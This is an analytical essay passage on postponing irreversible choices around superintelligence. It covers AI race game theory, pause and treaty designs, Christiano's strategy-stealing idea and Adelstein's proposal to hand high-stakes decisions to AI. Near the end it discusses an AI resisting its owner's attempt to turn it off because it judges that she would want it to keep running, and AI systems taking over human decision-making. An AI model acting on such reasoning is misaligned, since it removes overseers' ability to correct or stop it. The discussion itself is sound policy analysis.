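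Hardly anyone proposes a choice between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom next assumes that the risk declines as safety research advances. The best delay is then usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Very fast and very slow safety research both favour launching early, because fast research soon makes the system safe enough, while slow research barely improves it as people die waiting.

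Safety research might go fastest once researchers can test the finished system directly. Bostrom finds that, if so, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claims are more limited. The paper considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In the discussion under the version on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom says he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance.

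The models also leave out most of the moral questions that advocates of postponement worry about. Bostrom sets aside digital minds with moral status, and the catastrophe in his calculations kills people. A launch that kept all humans healthy for 1,400 years but relied on the suffering of a trillion digital workers would count as a success in his models. His results are a serious objection to slowing medical progress for decades, but they have little bearing on how long to wait before deciding what digital workers are owed.

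A general delay would be hardest on people who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safer one. A few more decades of reflection would burden them more than the healthy young philosopher who asks for it. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the optimal delay.

### Delaying one choice instead of everything

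A postponement could lead to deaths, depending on what people postpone. A pause in all advanced AI research might delay a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Every patient alive today could still receive that cure just as soon if the only thing postponed were permanent claims to other star systems, and this delay would reduce the future's value only by the tiny share that Christiano estimates.

People who accept a general pause also have to give up much more. Christiano points out that to pause competition completely, rivals would have to stop any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. He is more inclined to restrict certain binding commitments that AI might make possible. For instance, a man who has just joined an extreme political movement might want to instruct his AI systems to protect his new beliefs from all future argument. If the law made him wait before doing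 this, he could still hold those beliefs, vote on them and try to convert his neighbours.

Sometimes an irreversible choice is hard to separate from the technology that makes it possible. The same AI that finds new medicines might also let a government staff its army with permanently loyal machines. Rules about how people may use a system can separate the two, but only if someone can enforce them. Postponing a choice can also require action. To leave open the question of whether possibly sentient software has moral status, companies would have to avoid creating it, or at least give it some protection until people know more.

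### Ways to arrange a delay

A fixed-term ban is the simplest arrangement. Governments agree that nobody will do a certain thing for, say, 20 years. Everyone can understand the rule and knows when it ends. But the end date doesn't depend on how well people understand the question. They might find the answer in five years, or know no more after 20 than they did at the start.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause on AI could go wrong, two of which concern timing. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when they need to. A temporary pause may also become permanent, perhaps through a series of extensions that nobody describes as permanent.

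To avoid stopping too early, governments could agree now on a ban that takes effect only when a certain event occurs. The trigger might be the first credible design for a self-sufficient settlement in another star system, or AI research reaching some multiple of its former speed. Governments would give up little today by agreeing to this. Rivals may also find it easier to agree while none of them knows who will reach the trigger first.

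Parties that agree to start a ban at a set trigger would still have to agree on when it had been crossed. If a ban had been due to start when Anthropic's progress doubled, the company could have cited one figure from METR's range of estimates and its critics another. The company closest to a trigger will usually have the best information about it and the strongest reason to deny having crossed it.

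Another approach is to require wide consent before anyone may act. A treaty could forbid permanent claims in space until, for example, three-quarters of countries had approved a plan for sharing it. The wait would then end when enough countries agreed, and no leader could settle the matter alone. However, the more consent the rule requires, the easier it becomes for a small group to block every plan forever, which is one of Robin Hanson's complaints about the long reflection. The drafters also have to decide what happens in the meantime, because a minority can keep that default in place. A minority could leave digital minds unprotected if protecting them required the approval of three-quarters of countries, or prevent them from existing if creating them did.

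Governments can also put an expiry date on decisions they make now. A legislature that needed a rule on voting by AI systems could adopt one for ten years, after which it would lapse unless a new vote renewed it. This is useful when people cannot avoid deciding, because a choice that might have been permanent becomes temporary. It works less well if the rule gives power to those who will vote on renewal. If ten billion digital minds receive the vote in the first year, they will have a large say in whether to keep it. An expiry date also cannot undo what people did while the rule was in force. For example, the end of a mining lease does not restore the minerals already extracted.

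The end of a delay could depend on evidence instead of a date or a vote. Bostrom models this for the safety of superintelligence. The decision-maker starts out unsure which of seven values, from 1 to 99 per cent, is the true risk of catastrophe. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail. In this model, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

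Moral questions have no test of this kind. The nearest equivalent may be agreement among people who have thought about a question independently. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they did not, he says, he would begin to doubt that a correct view exists. But their agreement would be weak evidence if they had all taken advice from the same AI model.

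For most irreversible choices, combining designs seems better than using any one alone. A ban could begin when a trigger is met, last for a fixed term, and end early if enough countries agreed on a plan. The fixed term would limit the power of a stubborn minority, and the chance to end the ban early would give everyone a reason to use the time well.

### Lowering the peak of an intelligence explosion

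Postponing choices one at a time is harder when new ones arrive every week. In an intelligence explosion, the greatest pressure would come in the fastest months, so even a modest reduction in the top speed could give people much more time to think. Spreading a century of progress over 20 years instead of ten would halve the average pace without giving up any discoveries. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three ways to lower the top speed: a secure lead, regulation and an earlier start.

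A country or company that is far enough ahead can slow down during the most dangerous stretch and still finish first. With a two-year lead, for instance, it could spend 18 months on testing and public debate. This is the easiest of the three options to carry out because the leader needs no agreement with its rivals. But the leader has to know how large its lead is and believe that nobody will steal its models. Trying to build such a lead also encourages everyone else to race. And if it works, one government or company will have the most powerful technology in the world and much control over how long the rest of humanity can deliberate.

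Regulation could slow everyone at once, perhaps by limiting how much computing power developers may use to improve their AI systems, so that no single developer would have to sacrifice its position. However, the rules have to cover nearly every serious competitor, including those abroad. Bostrom warns that work may otherwise continue in secret or move to less scrupulous actors. He also worries that national security exemptions could push AI development into the military, where the public sees less of it.

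Starting to automate AI research earlier, while chips are still relatively scarce, could slow the transition. The shortage would limit the pace, and developers would use up some of the easier software improvements before they had enough computing power to exploit them all at once. People would get more years of moderately fast change, with increasingly capable AI to advise them, instead of a few years of extremely fast change. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could have the opposite effect, because if AI development stops while hardware and algorithms keep improving, progress may be explosive when it resumes.

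The objection is that an earlier start would certainly shorten the time to prepare but might not slow the peak. If far more software improvements remain than developers expected, the explosion will be just as fast and will arrive sooner. A company that wants to go faster anyway can also use the argument for starting early as an excuse. That argument is weaker now than in early 2025, since AI is already speeding up AI research and much of the chance to start early has gone.

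## The case that competition makes postponement infeasible or harmful

A delay lasts only if rivals accept it or somebody forces it on them. Critics argue that rivals will not accept it, because anyone who waits will lose to rivals who don't, and that a power strong enough to make everyone wait would be more dangerous than the hasty choices it prevented. A person can hold either claim without the other. For example, someone might think that a world government could easily keep humanity out of other star systems for a thousand years, and oppose such a government because it would have that much power.

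### Whoever waits loses

The infeasibility argument grants that everyone might be better off waiting. Suppose every government agrees that people should think for another century before claiming the stars. Each also knows that if it waits and another does not, there may be nothing left for it to claim, and that the others know this too. They could all sincerely favor waiting and still build probes to claim the stars first.

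*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets out, and then disputes, the argument critics make against a moratorium on superintelligence. They hold that each of two competing states does better by continuing, even if both would prefer a joint stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, pointed out that soon after campaigners called for a ban in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. The institute concluded that the US would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

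Whether a leading country can postpone without being overtaken depends largely on the size of its lead. According to Anthropic, China's AI labs have world-class talent, are not far behind in model intelligence, and struggle to keep up only because they lack computing power. A country with a lead of a few months might lose it in the time a parliamentary inquiry takes.

Even a signed agreement to postpone may not work. Each side must be able to verify that the other is complying, and the agreement would not bind competitors that emerge later.

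### Two countries and a rushed choice

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Two countries are competing to settle a lasting question, such as who will own the resources of space. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets *s*, which measures how well it can live with the winner's choice. Each country can wait until people have thought the question through, or it can rush. If either rushes, both countries' payoffs fall by 30 per cent. A country that rushes alone wins 90 per cent of the time. If both rush or both wait, each wins half the time.

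The average payoffs are then:

- Both wait: (100 + *s*) / 2 each.
- One rushes alone: 0.7 × (90 + 0.1*s*) for that country, and 0.7 × (10 + 0.9*s*) for the one that waits.
- Both rush: 0.7 × (100 + *s*) / 2 each.

| What the countries do | If the loser gets 0 | If the loser gets 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 50 each | 80 each |
| One rushes, the other waits | 63 for the one that rushes, 7 for the other | about 67 for the one that rushes, 45 for the other |
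| Both rush | 35 each | 56 each |

If the loser gets nothing, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and end up with 35 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had waited. If the loser gets 60, a country that breaks a joint wait lowers its own payoff from 80 to 67, so the wait is stable. Joint waiting becomes stable once the loser's payoff, *s*, reaches about 30.

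Even with sharing, a country that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too, until the loser gets as much as the winner. When *s* is 60, for example, rushing yields 56 and waiting yields 45. Waiting is therefore the better bet only if a country is confident enough that its rival will also wait. It must think this at least 47 per cent likely when *s* is 60, and at least 80 per cent likely when *s* is 40.

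Waiting also becomes more attractive as haste becomes more destructive. If a rushed choice destroyed more than 44 per cent of the value, a joint wait would be stable even if the loser got nothing. Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern in a more detailed model, in which two states race or pause and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is bad enough, both pause. If it is less bad and the states are nearly level, both race. Between these outcomes, in some cases both would prefer a joint pause but each fears the other will exploit it, and in others a cautious leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

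These results hold only if the racers themselves care about what is lost by rushing. Unlike extinction, which nearly everyone fears, a moral mistake worries only those who think they might be making one. A regime that is certain of its ideology does not think it loses anything by imposing it early. In the example, rushing alone is worth 90 + 0.1*s* to such a regime, and no offer short of full equality would persuade it to wait.

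*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) offers some reassurance, but the same difficulty limits it. The paper models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. When AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, and if it is high enough, racing permanently no longer makes sense for either. So selfish competitors can restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. But a company that mistreats digital minds may face no such disaster, and might even make more money.

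### A model of the race

The two-country example leaves out how much a competitor knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in a model that many later writers have built on. Armstrong and his coauthors designed the model for AI safety, but they think it also fits other technological races with a large prize for finishing first.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *p* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *p*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1,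 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its precautions slightly, by *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *p* × *e*, so the team gains *εpe*/*μ*. But it also loses *ε*/*n*, because it wins one race in *n* and those wins are now more dangerous. The gain and loss are equal when *p* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

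If everyone's capability is public, the leader needs to cut only enough precautions to discourage the runner-up. It takes a fraction *p* = Δ/*e* of full precautions, where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the level of enmity, or full precautions if Δ is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 40 per cent of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

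The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, so that the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
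| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, less enmity between teams makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities raises the danger. A team that learns it has a close rival gains a reason to cut corners.

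Enmity plays the same role here as *s* does in the two-country example. A competitor has low enmity if it would be content with the winner's choice after losing, and competitors who expect this will spend more time on precautions or on thinking. However, the teams choose their precautions only once, and they cannot negotiate, stop, or respond when a rival speeds up. The model therefore shows how dangerous a race can become, but it cannot show that the race is unavoidable, because it assumes that everyone is racing.

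### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Rivals such as the United States and China can raise *s* by agreement, for instance by guaranteeing the loser a fifth of the world's later resources. Suppose that fifth is worth 60 to the loser, because the first resources a country receives matter most, and the other four-fifths are worth 95 to the winner. Waiting together then gives each country an average of 77.5, compared with 64 for rushing alone. The winner gives up little under this deal, and neither country gains by rushing while the other waits.

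Such a deal can still help if a ruler values each additional galaxy equally, because it reduces the reward for rushing. In that case the total is fixed at 100, and the winner has to give up more, about 23 per cent in this example, before waiting together becomes stable.

Both countries gain from signing an agreement only while either might lose. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about power within a country. Today nearly all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government. As it becomes clearer who might use AI to gain that control, those people will have more reason and more power to resist restrictions.

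A promise of 60 is also worth less if the loser doubts that the winner will keep it. If the winner has a two-in-three chance of keeping it, the promise is worth 40, and each country will wait only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will wait too. At an even chance, the promise is worth only 30 and both countries go back to rushing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a commercial version of such a deal, in which AI companies each pledge to give away a large part of any extremely large profits they make. The paper adds this pledge to the Armstrong model, where it has the same effect as lowering enmity. In the earlier example, the leader had a lead of 0.2 and faced a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If every company pledges half its windfall and values a donated dollar at 80 per cent of a dollar it keeps, that leader's precautions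 rise from 40 to 72 per cent. Its own expected payoff also rises, from 0.40 to about 0.65, because disaster is much less likely.

They also find that companies usually have no reason to leave the agreement when they learn who is ahead. The exception is a company with such a large lead that it would take full precautions anyway, because it pays for the pledge without gaining any safety from it.

That makes an early pledge believable while the race continues, but afterwards the winner may be strong enough to ignore the courts, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge. Changing the percentages cannot solve this, because the loser needs some power over the winner even after losing.

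AI might eventually supply that power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two nations could verifiably program their automated armies to obey a treaty, or have specially built AI systems enforce it. But the technology may arrive only when the race is nearly over, and the countries have to sign much earlier. A binding treaty could also remain in force after both sides regret it. A treaty that fixes each side's share and its right to take part in later decisions would be safer than one that fixes the answers to moral questions, since making those answers unbreakable would be the hasty choice everyone was trying to avoid.

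### Cheats and newcomers

Even if rivals want to wait, each must be able to catch the other cheating in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this could get harder as a pause goes on. If two countries freeze their most capable AI but keep adding chips, then the longer the pause has lasted, the faster either one can move if it secretly restarts.

In the example, a follower is six months behind the leader and computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but after two years it needs less than six. The leader has to notice and respond within that time, so it has to pay for more inspection as the pause continues. Once the time falls below about seven months, inspection costs more than cooperation is worth. The agreement stops being sustainable after 19 months. If inspection costs half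 as much, the agreement is sustainable for 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never begins.

These figures depend on invented payoffs and don't describe any actual country. Still, the five-year pause on the most advanced AI proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would need either much cheaper inspection than this or an additional freeze on new chips. A pause of tens of thousands of years would be infeasible unless something replaced rivalry altogether.

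Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond. In the Armstrong model, however, knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because teams choose their precautions once and can respond to news of a close rival only by taking more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continuously and can respond to cheating by racing. An agreement to wait is more like their model, so openness should help sustain it.

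Governments may not tolerate that much openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates this question from whether inspection would work, and suggests that steering AI's development may be more feasible than restricting it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that would reassure a rival can also expose a country's weaknesses. Gan's model includes the resources needed for inspection but leaves out this danger, so it may be too optimistic.

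Moral agreements are also harder to verify than agreements about chips, which inspectors can count, or rockets, which satellites can detect. If governments agreed not to create any digital minds, inspectors would have to know which programs have minds, and the governments would have agreed to wait because nobody knew that.

Newcomers make postponement harder even if the original rivals trust each other completely. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that an agreement could plausibly start with the United States and China, each bringing in its allies, but that it would become harder as AI development spread to more places. If each capable country or company had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that nobody broke it would be 90 per cent with two of them, 60 per cent with ten and 8 per cent with 50.

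In a race to settle space, a single defector could be enough to defeat a postponement, though one might not matter much if it were small and slow and the others could stop it. Having more competing developers can also make each of them hastier. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed.

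### The danger of an enforcer

If rivals will not wait voluntarily, others could try to force them. *The Closing Window* argues that international restraint on AI probably requires a credible threat of punishment, including military force in extreme cases. A few great powers might enforce such restraint for several years and then stop. The long reflection would need enforcement for centuries or more, and two of its critics, Felix Stocker in 2020 and the economist Robin Hanson in 2021, think that enforcing it for so long would defeat its purpose.

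Stocker doubts that humanity could even reach the point where the long reflection would start. To end the risk of extinction, people might have to create a world government or submit to one dominant state. Either would need enough authority to stop individuals and groups from acting in their own interests. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* summarizes the resulting objection that almost eliminating the risk would require large, irreversible decisions about space, world government and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions that people were supposed to save for the reflection.

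This is a serious problem for Ord's plan to put safety first. If people can become safe only by choosing a permanent form of world government, they will have made one of the most important choices before the reflection starts.

Hanson argues that societies normally change through many small, local choices, which tend to move in the same direction because people influence one another. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change that is very hard to reverse. For example, the world's cities were rebuilt around the car without a vote. A government that wanted to prevent all such change would have to monitor how people worked, raised children and used new inventions, and intervene whenever their habits were leading to a permanent change. Hanson thinks this would take far more intrusive control than guarding a few rockets and laboratories to prevent nuclear wars or pandemics, and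 that it would amount to a world government.

He also expects that after centuries in a static society devoted to discussing values, many people would come to see that society as the proper way to live. If ending the wait required a broad consensus, they could keep it going forever. Stocker similarly asks why people who had managed to spend 10,000 years on philosophy together would ever want to stop, and doubts that they could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum.

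AI makes a world government that enforces postponement more dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a world government with no rival states, and with AI to preserve its rules, might keep the same constitution for an extremely long time. A badly run country today can lose people and trade to its neighbours, and some critics add that this competition also exposes errors in its thinking. A world government would face no such competition, and a small yearly risk of permanent tyranny would build up over the centuries, as a yearly risk of extinction does.

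Ord has written that a single world state could lead to global totalitarianism or fix bad values permanently, and he would prefer the fewest binding rules that could stop one or two countries from ruining everyone's future. Other defenders of a long reflection reply that it could allow any change that people could in principle reverse, however difficult. Hanson answers that reversibility always depends on how much effort a reversal would take, and that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if very difficult reversals count.

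I think that exchange exposes a real gap in the proposal.

Defenders of a ban on changes that are hard to reverse would have to say how difficult a reversal must be before the ban applies, and a stricter ban requires a stronger enforcer.

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions, so his objection is much weaker against a narrow ban than against a general halt. Enforcing a treaty against interstellar probes, for example, would require monitoring launch sites but not family life. Bans also differ in how much they tempt people to cheat. Almost everyone would have a selfish reason to break a ban on drugs that extended life past 120, while few people would gain soon from an expensive probe that takes decades to arrive.

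### Amodei's case against a stop

Anthropic's chief executive wants AI companies to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

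Only the first reason is relevant to feasibility. It explains why democracies should not stop alone, but it does not show that they and their rivals could never stop together. The other two are reasons not to want a stop even if everyone would join. Amodei says his own company would stop if it had to, so he presumably means that a stop by everybody is infeasible.

Amodei does not object to delay. In his September essay, he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and would also give the public more time to deliberate. His November proposals include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model is allowed to help build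 its successors.

Dario Amodei also responds to the fear of China. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, waiting a little does not necessarily mean losing.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China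 seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

Lifland's plan would test whether postponement is feasible, which would use up some of the American lead, but perhaps not all of it. In Gan's example, a leader that is six months ahead and stops completely has 12 months before its rival catches up, because the rival makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap narrows. If the example is roughly right, that would be enough time for a serious attempt at negotiation.

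Amodei's reasons also have little force against postponing one moral choice. A treaty that delayed permanent claims to other star systems would neither help an authoritarian state build AI first nor hold back AI's benefits.

### What the infeasibility argument proves

The argument proves that a self-interested competitor will not wait if the winner takes nearly everything, those who rush gain more than they lose by rushing, and nobody can detect cheating in time. Better arguments for patience will not change that unless they change what the competitors want. The argument also shows why one careful actor cannot do much alone. In the two-country example, a country that waits while its rival rushes gets 7 out of 100.

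The argument usually takes for granted that the conditions hold. How much the loser gets depends partly on deals that rivals could still make and partly on how rich AI makes everyone, since a country might care less about coming second if it would still be extremely well off. Some researchers doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage at all. But Roussel and colleagues, who think a moratorium could serve each state's interests, concede that the room for one currently looks limited.

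The argument also assumes that the rival will rush. In the example, if the loser gets a generous share, there are two stable outcomes: both countries wait, or both rush. The payoffs alone do not determine which one they reach. Each country waits if it thinks the other probably will, so a government that keeps telling its public that the other side will never wait gives the other side a good reason to rush.

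## The case for protecting or speeding up deliberation instead of slowing down

Even if rivals will not wait for one another, people could still try to think well while the race goes on. Paul Christiano would leave the competing to AI systems so that people could deliberate at their own pace. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics online, would also let AI systems do much of the deliberating. A large part of the appeal is that neither plan requires the United States to trust China to stop.

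### Alice and Bob leave the race to their AI systems

Christiano's Alice and Bob disagree about what the world should be like, and they are also rivals for wealth and power. They could compete now and think later, like a banker who plans to make a fortune and then decide which causes deserve it. But years of competing would change them, and they might no longer want what they wanted when they made the plan. Aligned AI might let them compete and think at the same time:

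1. Alice and Bob each put AI systems in charge of their property. The systems make money, fight if they have to, and keep their owners safe.
2. The systems collect flexible influence, meaning money, computing power and anything else that will be useful whatever their owners eventually decide.
3. Alice and Bob think, talk and slowly change their minds. They could add so little to the systems' efforts that they lose nothing by ignoring the competition.
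4. Once they know what they want, they tell the systems to spend the influence on it.

If this decoupling works, Alice's moral conclusions do not depend on who is winning, and she can take her time reaching them without losing any of her share of the future. If the AI is misaligned, the plan backfires, because Alice's best way to keep up with Bob might be to build systems that aim to win, and those systems would end up competing with her too.

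Christiano imagines people living fairly ordinary lives in the meantime. They would accept cures for hunger and disease but would be slow to alter their own minds, even once they knew how to make themselves much smarter. He trusts moral change that happens as people argue, adjust their customs a little and raise another generation.

He first pictured this lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation. When a commenter pressed him, he conceded that biological humans might not have that long. His best guess, which he did not think very likely, was that rivals would first reach agreements quickly to keep slow thinkers from falling far behind. People would then finish deliberating at different times over years or decades. So decoupling may still need rivals to cooperate, though they would not have to stop competing first.

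### The strategy-stealing assumption

Alice can deliberate without losing influence only if her AI systems keep up with everyone else's. Christiano hopes they will because of the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. If the unaligned AI gets rich from solar farms, Alice's AI can build solar farms too and pay the profits into her account.

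Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and equally capable systems of its own. If all 100 competitors can use the same strategies, none should expect to do better than the rest, so humans should expect to keep 99 per cent. By the same reasoning, if Alice starts with 60 per cent and Bob with 40, she should expect to finish with 60 whether or not she has made up her mind.

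At best, then, decoupling preserves the shares that people start with. Someone who owns nothing when the AI transition begins would have plenty of time to think but no resources to use afterwards. Digital minds would probably start with nothing too.

Christiano doubts that the assumption is strictly true but thinks it is close enough to be a useful starting point. He lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that people want things besides influence. If humans invest only a tenth of their 99 per cent in the long-term future while the AI invests all of its 1 per cent, the AI makes about 9 per cent of the total investment. Another is that a small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half, a threat the majority could not copy. Christiano has no firm view on how serious such threats would be. He points out that a majority can sometimes stop a minority instead of copying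 its strategy.

In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Dai describes a small game in which the assumption fails. Player A gets 3 points for winning, 2 if B wins, and none if both lose. Player B gets 3 for winning and none otherwise. A moves first and can pass, surrender, or press a button that has a 60 per cent chance of making A win and a 40 per cent chance of making both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

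B will press the button if it gets the chance, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, even though both players have the same moves and A goes first. A loses because it would rather accept B's victory than risk disaster, and B does not have the same preference. Two rivals find it easier to wait for each other when both can accept losing, but if only one can, the other may take everything.

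Strategy-stealing is also harder when the winning strategy is morally doubtful. Suppose Bob's systems get ahead by running billions of digital workers with no legal protection. Alice's systems can copy this only if she is willing to risk mistreating beings that matter. If she refuses, she could fall behind quickly, like the careful country whose share of output fell from a half to a fifth in ten years. Alice may have planned to spend 20 years on the ethics of digital minds, but her systems need an answer in the first year. So even though decoupling lets her put off deciding how to use her resources, she has much less time to decide which ways of acquiring them are acceptable.

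Later generations of AI pose a related problem. Alice wants each new system to share her values, so she has to test it thoroughly before relying on it. A rival who cares only that his systems become powerful can skip most of that testing. The harder it is to check a new system's values, the larger his advantage.

### Persuasion, early winners and unclear wishes

If Alice's AI does whatever she wants, an enemy who cannot defeat the AI can try to change what she wants. She could protect herself by talking to nobody, but she needs other people's arguments and experience to deliberate well. Some ideas may also spread more easily than others. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win more converts than a subtler and better one.

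He suggests that Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, or agree early on not to manipulate each other. If they separate, meeting again is hard because either might have become hostile in the meantime. They could share detailed records of what had happened to them, but he expects the process to be messy and doubts anyone can fully separate deliberation from competition here. Dai replied that in a sane civilisation many people would already be studying what counts as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against it, but he thought almost nobody was.

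Alice or Bob could also win before they have agreed on anything. Christiano suggests that they could quickly make a minimal deal and leave the details for later. For instance, they could both avoid finding out who was ahead until they had agreed on the rest. Or the winner could wait for much better technology, predict what they would have agreed to if neither had known who was ahead, and divide the resources accordingly.

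Christiano's strangest suggestion is that if Alice won, she could simulate a world in which Bob had won. If she did this carefully enough, she could not rule out that she was in a simulation Bob was running to see how well she would treat him, so she would have a reason to be generous. Christiano calls these ideas "pretty weird" and says he has no real story about how to cope with the problem. It is hard to imagine a president agreeing not to know whose army is stronger. The other two ideas depend on the winner choosing to be fair when it no longer has to be, and an early treaty has the same weakness.

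A different objection, from one commenter, is that in a strange enough situation there may be no fact about what Alice intends. Suppose Bob's AI proposes that the two systems merge and adopt a blend of their owners' values. Alice has never considered this, and her AI cannot confidently guess what she would say. If it asks her, she has to deliberate about the competition, which decoupling was supposed to spare her. Bob's side also has a reason to keep creating situations like this, because an opponent is easiest to beat when it doesn't understand what is happening. The commenter expected the competition to overwhelm the human owners quickly unless something limited it.

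Christiano answered a similar worry from Dai by saying that an AI has to understand only a few general wishes, such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". It should also interpret "control" as its owner would after careful thought, because in a complicated situation she may be unable to tell whether she still has it. Dai worried that an AI might resist its owner's attempt to turn it off if it believed she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that the AI also has to respect her wish to be able to correct it. This is reassuring if the AI understands her well, but it will understand her least in situations unlike any she has faced before.

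Christiano acknowledges that even perfect decoupling would have a drawback, because competition curbs some bad thinking. A community with absurd beliefs about the world usually loses money and members to its neighbours, but under decoupling it could keep its full share of the universe and waste it. He hopes that rivals could keep competing in harmless ways, for example by trying to make their countries good places to live.

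### Handing moral decisions to AI

Decoupling leaves moral thinking to people, who do it slowly. AI systems could do it much faster, either as advisers or as decision-makers. As advisers, they could produce a century's worth of arguments and objections in a week, but citizens would still need time to read them, argue and vote. Letting AI systems make the decisions would remove that delay, but citizens would lose much of their self-government.

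In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants the systems to think about ethics and let their own values change as a result, rather than follow today's human values forever.

Adelstein was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. According to its notes on his interview with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that letting the future unfold without anyone guiding it would be barely better. He concludes that the most promising route to a great future is to build AI systems that people can trust to do moral philosophy.

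He also argues from democracy. Digital minds may eventually far outnumber humans. If they deserve political rights, giving every mind an equal vote would put AI in charge, while keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise most of the population. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that digital minds deserve the vote, which is one of the questions people wanted more time to settle.

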